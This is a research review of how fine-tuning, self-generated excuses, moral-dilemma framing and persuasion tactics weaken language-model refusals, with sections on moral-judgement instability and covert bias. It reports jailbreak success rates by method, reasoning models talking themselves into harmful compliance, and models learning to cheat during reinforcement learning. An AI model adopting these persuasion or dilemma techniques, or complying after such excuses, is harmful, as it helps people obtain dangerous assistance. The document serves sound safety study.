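The degradation that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only for models that meet all three conditions. They confirmed that F is concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure curvature coupling, the condition their argument depends on most, because it would take too much computation. Instead they calculated how much the parameter changes from each dataset overlapped with the sensitive directions. The overlap separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when they trained all the parameters, but not when they used LoRA, a less computationally demanding method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

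The table gives average harmfulness, from 1 to 5, on 520 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all parameters | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all parameters | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
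| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or maths problems, but the same 100 maths problems made Qwen far more harmful under either training method. The effect therefore also depends heavily on the model.

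Guo and colleagues found that safety was indeed more concentrated than ordinary knowledge, with a single direction accounting for 49 percent of the measured curvature, compared with 27 percent for science questions. But alignment had made the curvature for safety about 100 times smaller across most layers, so the aligned model did not start in an especially sharp spot. The sharpness returned during harmless fine-tuning, when the curvature rose 11-fold in part of the last layer.

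The fine-tuning also damaged Llama's general abilities. The 100 examples that broke its safety training cut its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0 percent, which is close to guessing. With LoRA, 100 examples left the MMLU score at 68.2 percent and the attack success rate at only 2.4 percent. Some of Llama's loss of safety was therefore due to general damage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU and still became unsafe. LoRA also protected Llama less with more data, and the attack success rate reached 44.8 percent after 5,000 examples.

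Under both the elasticity and geometric accounts, fine-tuning can weaken alignment even when the data contains no harmful content. Elasticity predicts that the model returns to its pretrained behaviour, with a strength that depends on the amount of data, while the geometric account predicts only that it departs from safe behaviour. The contrast between LoRA and full training favours the geometric account, since the datasets were the same size and only how the parameters could change differed.

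More safety data also helps, but attack success rates fall more slowly than in inverse proportion to the amount of data. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000, and both then refused every test request. After further training on 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 85.7 percent of the time against the first version and 59.6 percent against the second. For Qwen, the corresponding rates were 72.4 and 67.5 percent.

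### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Training in mathematics or programming can also weaken refusals, and a reasoning model's written chain of thought partly shows why. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared aligned models with versions that developers had trained further to reason. On 313 harmful requests, attack success rates rose from below 5 percent to between 60 and 95 percent after the reasoning training.

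The reasoning models often reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests. When asked how to steal customers' card details, a model might assume that the user was a security tester, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. When asked to classify the requests, the models still labeled 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe, so they could still recognize harm.

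To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers took 102 cases of self-jailbreaking and regenerated each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences lowered an internal measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9 points and raised a measure of compliance by 3.1. The replacements barely changed either measure. Pushing the model's activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also made it refuse more often.

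The excuses seem to contribute, but they don't fully explain why the models comply. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so many harmful answers came without it. In the model Yong and Bach studied most closely, the tendency to comply was already much stronger at the end of the user's request, before any reasoning. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that whether a reasoning model refuses or complies is largely determined before it begins to reason. An excuse may sometimes justify a decision the model was already likely to make.

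### Drunk texts and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by changing the kind of writer it imitates. In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) fine-tuned models on about 57,000 messages by people who were drunk or wrote as if they were. Llama 2 7B then complied with 51 of 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 with 41. When the models were only instructed to act drunk, Llama 2 7B complied with 31 and GPT-4 with 21.

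The models also became more accepting of sharing secrets. *“Drunk” AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026) reports that, in stories where one person had told another a secret, GPT-4 originally judged it acceptable to pass the secret on in 6 percent of cases. This rose to 54 percent when the researchers told it to act drunk and to 75 percent after fine-tuning.

Removing the about 11,000 toxic messages from the training data did not make the models safer, and training on ordinary dialogues with added typing errors had much less effect, so neither toxicity nor spelling mistakes were enough to explain the result. Shetty and colleagues suggest that models pick up on the sort of process that produced their training data. On this view, the messages taught the models to write like someone with few inhibitions, and this carried over to requests unrelated to drinking.

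A similar idea may explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. In the best-known case, Betley and others trained models to write insecure computer code. More recently, full training on bad medical advice in Springer and colleagues' experiment more than tripled both models' harmfulness scores on requests that were mostly unrelated to medicine. Springer and colleagues cite work that traces such changes to internal features associated with a particular persona. To complement that work, they offer their geometric explanation, in which narrow training does broad harm when its updates overlap with the directions that safety depends on. This explanation is still tentative because their overlap score failed for LoRA.

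Emergent misalignment can also arise without a deliberately bad dataset. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others, models learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and then behaved worse in unrelated safety tests (cited in Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*). More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

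### How little it takes to keep or restore refusals

A handful of safety examples can make a large difference to a model's behavior. We would not expect this if pretraining's pull on the model were proportional to the amount of pretraining data. Yong and Bach mixed 50 examples of reasoning about safety into the 1,000 science and mathematics examples used to train one of their reasoning models. The model then refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. It still produced excuses for complying in about 37 percent of its safe answers, but it no longer acted on them.

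Repairing the damage takes just as little training. After fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring the attack success rate back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. A model that refused everything would also score zero, but that is unlikely here because most results on general tests held steady. The researchers could also restore many refusals without training by starting the model's answer with an apology, which cut the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra safety examples.

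This quick recovery is hard to reconcile with elasticity, because it shows that a model can return to alignment as easily as it can move away from it. Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the ability to recognise harm in place and disrupts only the step from recognition to refusal, which would better explain the recovery. Zhao and colleagues' finding that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal also supports this explanation.

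Safety training can protect a model even when later training rewards harmful behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models to please simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement in something harmful. In a setting where the model played a therapist, the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B learned to exploit these users, while chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour.

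This is probably because the models learned only from answers they wrote themselves. If safety training has made harmful answers rare, further training has few of them to reinforce, much as a shallowly aligned model gets few chances to learn to recover from a harmful opening. This doesn't protect a model when someone else supplies the harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues did.

The protection has limits even in reinforcement learning. One Qwen model with 4 billion parameters resisted for the first half of its training and then became more exploitative than the smaller models. Larger models behaved better in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but worse when they gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues compared base and chat models only in the therapy setting. Some of the models in which Yong and Bach found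 self-jailbreaking had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, on mathematics and similar tasks, so safety can weaken even when the training never rewards a harmful answer.

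## Can moral arguments talk a model out of its safeguards?

The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied made up their own excuses for complying with harmful requests. A user can also supply the excuse, in the form of a moral argument. If a model can weigh one harm against another, someone may persuade it that a harmful act is the lesser evil. A model that only checked requests against a list of forbidden topics would not have this weakness, but it would be a poor adviser to a doctor or a philosophy student. This conflict between usefulness and safety is a case of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

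### Harmful requests framed as dilemmas

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. A second model wrapped each request in a dilemma where refusing would lead to disaster, and kept up the argument over several turns. The table compares the results with those of eight earlier attacks.

| Model | Best of the 8 other attacks | Moral dilemmas |
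|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 83% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 70% |
| Vicuna 13B | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 14% |

The dilemmas beat every other attack on four of the eight models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they did worse than two other multi-turn attacks. So moral reasoning is a weak point, but some models are more vulnerable to other attacks.

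None of the eight is a current model. Chua and colleagues also tested three somewhat newer reasoning models on 100 requests from another set, and reasoning before answering evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. Using dilemmas instead of direct requests raised the attack success rate from 0 to 6 percent on Kimi K2 Thinking, from 6 to 32 percent on DeepSeek R1, and from 3 to 46 percent on Qwen3 32B.

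The exact success rates are uncertain. In a separate test of defences on 50 of the original requests, the dilemmas succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B 36 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in the original test, and the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain the gap. In the same test of defences, a filter placed around the model cut success from 76 to 16 percent on DeepSeek-V3, but only from 56 to 36 percent on GPT-4o.

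It is also unclear how much the moral argument contributes to the attack's success. The researchers wrote dilemmas in the style of four ethical theories, and all four worked about equally well on DeepSeek-V3 (76 to 79 percent), with somewhat larger differences on Llama (58 to 70 percent) and GPT-4o (46 to 61 percent). They conclude that the weakness lies in moral reasoning generally, but the results might equally mean that the content of the argument hardly matters. Many theories of duty forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, so a dilemma based on duty ought to be a poor way to justify a harmful act, yet it worked nearly as well as the others. Perhaps the models took a position early in the conversation and then stayed consistent with it, which could happen on any subject. Testing this would require a control conversation with the same length and pressure but no moral content. The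 eight other attacks differ from the dilemmas in too many ways to serve as that control.

### What happens inside the model

Chua and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, they measured how strongly the activations pointed in a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which they treat as a refusal direction. For harmful dilemmas, this signal was strong in the early layers and weak in the middle ones, where harmful and harmless dilemmas became hard to tell apart. They also estimated at each layer how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. In Llama, this probability rose early but was low through most of the second half of the network. They conclude that the models first detect the harm and that moral reasoning then suppresses the detection.

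Oddly, the refusal signal came back strongly in the last layer, even in conversations that ended in a harmful answer. Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the middle layers determine the model's words before its safety mechanism becomes active. This can't be right as stated, because a language model computes each token from its last layer.

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's request mostly track harmfulness, not refusal. Chua and colleagues measured at that point, using a direction derived from harmful and harmless requests, so their signal may be better read as representing harm than refusal. If so, the models recognised the harm and complied anyway. Either way, the measurements don't show that moral reasoning in particular causes the suppression, since other jailbreaks might produce the same pattern.

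### Discussing a dilemma without giving usable help

As a defence, Chua and colleagues trained models to help as usual when helping is harmless, and otherwise to discuss the ethics of the case without giving usable instructions. This distinction is sensible, because a model can argue that a starving man would be right to steal bread without explaining how to disable the shop's alarm.

To do this, they added a detector that reads the activations partway through the network and produces a number g between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful). This number controls a set of small add-on matrices in the later layers, so that each altered part of the network computes

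$$y = W_0x + (g+\epsilon)\cdot \text{LoRA}(x).$$

W₀ stands for the original parameters, LoRA(x) for the add-on's contribution, and ε for an optional minimum. If g and ε are both zero, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The dilemmas' success rate on requests held back for testing fell from 66 to 1 percent on Llama and from 44 to 1 percent on Mistral. The success rate of a persuasion attack that the training had not used fell from 20 to 0 percent on Llama and from 41 to 0 percent on Mistral.

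With the add-on, Llama refused 60 percent of the requests on one test of harmless prompts that look dangerous, up from 42 percent. A version trained on whole conversations refused only 19 percent, but its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU fell from 61 to 51 percent. Under the formula, that score would not have changed if the detector had stayed closed with ε at zero, so the add-on must have been active on at least some ordinary exam questions.

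The near-zero success rates are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers built the training examples from the same kind of dilemmas as the test. The main results cover harmful answers, needless refusals, general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not whether the model still reasons well about a real dilemma. Preserving that ability was the reason for preferring this defence to plain refusal.

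Newer models already seem to make a similar distinction between providing usable content and explaining a topic. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) rewrote 265 refused requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied with 263 of the rewritten requests every time.

### Ordinary persuasion

People often get their way by flattering someone or naming an expert, without arguing about right and wrong. In *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether this works on models by asking GPT-4o mini to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33 percent of plain requests and 72 percent of requests that used a persuasion tactic.

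The same group then ran a stricter study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Overall compliance rose from 35.3 percent with the control prompts to 51.3 percent with the persuasive ones.

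| Principle | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something smaller first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (little time) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% |

All 21 pairings of a model with a principle showed an increase, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In one of the largest, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with one steroid 6 percent of the time when the person asking was a stranger and 66 percent when the person was a relative.

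These rates are a poor measure of how often the models would help an ordinary user make drugs. Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes refused, because persuasion can't show an effect where the answer is already fixed. They also counted partial answers, which left out quantities or temperatures, as compliance. The rating scale records whether such details are present, not whether the chemistry is correct.

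The effect was smaller than in the earlier study, at 16 points instead of about 39. Part of the difference probably comes from the requests, because an insult is much easier to obtain than a synthesis. Newer models also seem to detect the tactics. In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers say that compliance drops sharply when a newer model detects an attempt at persuasion, and that they had to make some of their cues less obvious. The 16-point figure therefore better reflects the effect of careful persuasion than of clumsy flattery.

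Meincke and colleagues suggest that models pick up these responses from human text, where people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and that human raters then reinforce them by rewarding cooperative answers, but they say they don't know. They told Dolan that a survey of people in favour of complying made a model more likely to comply, but a survey of AIs had no effect. This fits their explanation quite well. The result for commitment could have a simpler explanation. By the time the model reaches the forbidden request, the conversation already contains an example of it answering a similar one, and models tend to continue a text the way it began.

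Jordan's experiment also counts against treating models as generally humanlike in this respect. People are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. Jordan tried this technique on nine models with 60 questions that asked for a negative verdict on some kind of institution. Compliance by Claude Opus 5 rose from 29.3 to 65.8 percent, while compliance by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. Of the three models that had yielded to all seven Wharton principles, Haiku 4.5 dropped by 16 points and the other two showed no clear change. On requests that models had refused in public safety tests, no model complied significantly more, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less. Most of those requests were for something usable, whereas the 60 questions asked only for an opinion.

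### How stable are moral verdicts?

A user who can't get dangerous help from a model may still be able to change its moral verdict. Early tests mostly asked models to judge given statements. *Denevil* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether models would write text that violates a moral principle. It generated 2,397 prompts covering more than 500 principles, adapted them to each model's weak points, and found most models misaligned. It also found that suitable written instructions about values substantially improved a model's conduct. Because the prompts targeted weak points, the results show that violations can occur but don't establish that they are typical.

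Researchers later asked whether the verdicts are steady enough to count as a model's values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could affect the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up.

The most thorough measurements come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, which used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged each dilemma in its original form and in 11 altered forms. The models changed their verdicts about 8 percent of the time when asked the same question again, so only rates well above that suggest an alteration had an effect. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. Cues meant to shift the blame, such as friends'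 opinions, changed 10.8 percent. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 percent, although the conflict stayed the same.

How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered at least as much. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5 percent. When the models received only the story, with no request for a verdict, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. The 9.2 percent figure is rough because a classifier had to infer verdicts from open-ended advice, and many answers contained no verdict. Four reasoning models tested on similar changes still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts.

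When a narrator added that they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more often, so the models were not simply siding with the narrator. The changes were also mostly in close cases. Verdicts that blamed everyone changed 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts against the other person. Changed verdicts are less worrying in cases where reasonable people would also waver, but a user can still get the answer they want more often by choosing how to tell the story.

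### Did chatbot training create the biases?

Some of this instability has a consistent direction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people do and tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models made the unselfish choice 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant doing nothing new, such as staying in a job that helps others, and about half the time when it meant taking action. People made it about half the time in both cases. On everyday dilemmas, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

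The tendency to say "no" may reflect a moral bias, or a bias towards the word "no" or whichever option comes last. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that a yes-or-no question ties the verdict to a particular word and to that word's position on the page. Reversing the question doesn't show which bias is responsible.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung's group compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Maier told Dolan that aligning the model for chatbot use had caused the biases.

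In the paper itself, Cheung and colleagues more cautiously call this origin likely. Their caution is justified, because the comparison covers one model family and doesn't identify which stage of chatbot training was responsible. A base model would also show no bias if it hardly followed the question. Centaur weakens that objection, because it had learned to answer such questions and still lacked the biases. But it had learned from people's answers, so we would expect it to share people's steadiness. The comparison does show that further training doesn't always produce the biases. If chatbot training did produce them, alignment added this weakness, unlike the harmful knowledge it failed to remove.

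### The alignment paradox

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues more broadly that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it for others to turn it to opposite values. According to the column, a model needs a clear distinction between good and bad to behave well. Once training has separated that distinction from everything else the model represents, an attacker can reverse it and leave the model's other abilities intact.

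The column gives three examples. Someone with access to a model's activations can shift them along the direction that separates good from bad, and a cleaner direction makes the shift more precise. Someone without access can use a prompt to draw out a bad persona. Someone can also have an aligned model write an answer and another model rewrite it to fit different values, using the aligned model's own skill at correcting text to produce the training data.

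For the second example, the column relies on theoretical work by Wolf and others, who showed that a long enough prompt can amplify any misaligned behaviour that still has some probability. A simple calculation shows what the paradox needs in addition. Suppose a model is a mixture of a good writer and a bad one, the bad one has a small share ε, and each sentence of a prompt fits the bad writer k times better. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad writer by k, and the two become equally likely after about

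$$n=\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\log k}$$

sentences. With ε at one in 1,000 and k at 2, this takes 10 sentences. If better alignment sharpens the distinction, so that k is 4, it takes only 5. But if the same training also cuts ε to one in a million, it takes 10 again. The paradox holds only if alignment sharpens the distinction faster than it suppresses the bad behaviour, and that is a question for experiments.

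The column says that Wolf and others found both theoretical and empirical support. Arditi and colleagues' discovery of a refusal direction also shows that steering can easily reverse alignment, but it doesn't show that better-aligned models are easier to reverse. *Do No Harm*, a small steering study posted on a forum, offers slight evidence of the opposite, since it found the newer Llama 3.3 harder to steer on moral questions than Llama 3.1.

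So far, comparisons of models under prompt attacks mostly count against the paradox. For example, extra safety training made R2D2 harder to jailbreak than Zephyr. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, dilemmas succeeded where the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless cases had blurred, and the defence worked by detecting harm before that point. Distinguishing harm more clearly seems to have protected those models. An attack can change a well-aligned model's behaviour more because the model starts out less harmful, but safety depends on how harmful it is afterwards.

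The third example is probably the hardest to prevent, since the rewriting happens outside the aligned model. This method works best for propaganda, where the attacker only needs to change the slant of a text. But if a model has declined to explain how to make a weapon, editing its answer won't recover the missing instructions.

### Openness and exploitability

A model that never changed its mind would resist all these arguments, but it would often be wrong. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several contextual factors that also shift people's moral judgements, including the framing of outcomes, emotional salience and the closeness of the people involved. Many of these shifts are justified, though not all. For example, a good adviser would change their answer to a question about opening a locked car after learning that a child is inside on a hot day.

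The difficulty is that the adviser can't see the car. Let p be the probability that the story is true, B the harm that help would prevent if it is, and H the harm that help would do if it isn't. Helping is better on balance when

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}.$$

For the car, B might be 100 times H, so helping makes sense if even 1 story in 100 is true. If someone instead says they need instructions for a biological weapon to stop an attack, H might be 1,000 times B, and helping would make sense only if more than 99.9 percent of such stories were true. Anyone can type such a story, and a more moving version is hardly more likely to be true. A model can therefore accept that an act would be right in the circumstances described and still reasonably refuse to help with it.

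A study could distinguish openness from exploitability by varying the quality of the reason separately from the pressure. Some conversations would add a relevant fact in neutral words, some would add flattery or insistence but no new fact, and others would add both or neither. An open model should respond to the fact and ignore the pressure. Suppose one model revises its verdict in 60 percent of cases after a good reason and 10 percent after a bad one, while another revises its verdict in 60 percent and 55 percent. The second model is the exploitable one, because the gap between its two rates is only 5 points, compared with 50 for the first. A model that never revises its verdict would have a gap of zero, so refusing to change would not count as good judgement.

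*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* partly separates the effect of pressure from the effect of good reasons by distinguishing edits that preserve a dilemma from cues that add to it. But as the paper acknowledges, an added cue mixes new evidence with rhetoric, so a small shift in a model's judgment may be reasonable. The Wharton prompts come closer to pure pressure, because praise and appeals to a shared family give a model no good reason to explain a drug synthesis. However, they include no matching condition that gives the model a good reason.

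Such a study would need to ask people beforehand which reasons should change the verdict, and exclude cases where they disagree or analyse them separately. It should include reasons for more caution as well as less, since a model that changes its verdict only towards compliance is not responding to reasons fairly. It should also repeat each question unchanged to measure noise, and score the verdict separately from any usable help the model gives. Training models on the reasons for good conduct might widen the gap between their responses to good and bad reasons, but a lower attack success rate alone would not show that the gap had widened.

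## Do hidden prejudices survive alignment training?

People can sway a model unintentionally through their names and ways of writing, as well as deliberately, by retelling a quarrel to make themselves look blameless.

Overt bias appears in a model's answers to direct questions about a group, while covert bias appears in its associations and decisions when nobody has asked about the group. Alignment training has reduced overt bias in most of the models researchers have compared. The evidence on covert bias is more mixed. Older models had a lot of it and some tests still find it, but recent hiring audits mostly find small gaps, often in favour of the groups one would expect to be disadvantaged.

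### Dialect as a hidden cue

The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in Nature. They used a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes applying it to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

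The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standardized American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities of different adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. A second comparison, using tweets that did not match in meaning, gave similar results.

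When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, its top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the models' covert stereotypes more negative than any recorded in experiments on people, including those from 1933. The comparison is loose because the people in those experiments described a named group, while the models described the writers of tweets.

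The models also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of dialect speakers and 62.1 percent of standard speakers. For first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of dialect speakers and 22.8 percent of standard speakers. A tweet is no reason to convict anyone, so these rates are a poor guide to how a model would handle a real trial. The difference between the groups matters more, because only the dialect had changed.

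The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback does. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert ones did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The gap grew because overt bias improved. The comparison covers one pair of models and 18 measurements, so it could have missed a moderate change in covert bias.

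### Models that pass direct tests

GPT-4 did very well on the usual tests of bias. On questions where the correct answer was that there was too little information to tell which of two people was at fault, it was right 98 percent of the time. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for bias less directly. They used a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with other concepts.

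Their version gives a model a shuffled list of words and has it write one of two group labels after each. If a and b are the labels, A and B are the words that a stereotype links to each, and N(a, A) is the number of A words that received the label a, then

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,A)}{N(a,A)+N(a,B)}+\frac{N(b,B)}{N(b,A)+N(b,B)}-1.$$

The score is 1 for a perfect stereotype, 0 for no bias and −1 for a perfect reversal. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts or humanities and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

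Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and three Llama 2 chat models, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19. Their test statistic implies an average effect of about 0.42 standard deviations, and the effect was strongest for race.

In a second test, models made decisions. For example, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. By a similar calculation, about 61 percent of decisions went against the disadvantaged group, where 50 percent would be neutral. GPT-4 showed much less bias when it judged one person at a time than when it had to choose between a man and a woman. In the one-person version, it endorsed women studying science 91 percent of the time and women studying humanities 100 percent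 of the time.

### Do word associations predict decisions?

In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. If a model decided evenly at a score of 0, it would decide against the disadvantaged group 73 percent of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its list of associations was in its context when it decided, which may account for some of the link. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far the result applies to real tasks.

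In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. The models said that transgender and cisgender patients deserve equal treatment, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender". When they had to choose which of two patients got a medical appointment, the GPT and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health care, and most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. This pattern follows stereotypes about who needs which service, and a general negative association would not have predicted it. The gaps shrank when both patients had equally urgent symptoms.

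Another problem with the racial part of the word test is that "black" and "white" are also colours. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. Alignment cut the share of biased answers to direct questions from 49.6 to 8.1 percent but raised the share of stereotyped word pairings from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the two words with typical Black and white first names, the aligned model's share of stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5 percent, below the neutral 50. When they made clear that the words meant colours, the share was 93.6 percent, close to the original result.

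Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. That rule is reasonable if the concern is what readers will see, but it is poor evidence that the model would treat a Black applicant worse, and the result with names suggests the opposite. Tests that use names like Ben and Julia don't have this ambiguity about whether a pairing is racial.

### Newer models that reason first

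More recent models still show bias on the word test, though reasoning sometimes reduces it. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test on 15 of the stereotypes.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (o3 for reasoning) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
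| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The large drop for Claude is easier to attribute to reasoning than the one for GPT, because the GPT row compares two different models. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in meaning but tend to appear near negative or positive words. Reasoning did not reduce those associations in any model, so it doesn't weaken everything a model has learned from word statistics. Apsel and Jones caution that a lower score may reflect better performance on this test rather than less bias elsewhere.

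### Hiring audits and overcorrection

Hiring audits measure a model's decisions directly. Researchers send it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as economists have long done with human employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran 24,024 such pairs on each of 14 models. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results for gender favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender.

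Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first overcorrected the bias and then became more balanced. The OpenAI results fit this explanation, but the audit includes only one model from before the reversal and no base models, so it can't show that alignment caused the change. The pattern is common. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models in which nearly all favoured women. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models marked Black men down and Black women up.

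Details in a prompt can bring out a bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) expanded hiring prompts with a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, always in favour of Black and female candidates, and instructions to avoid bias no longer worked.

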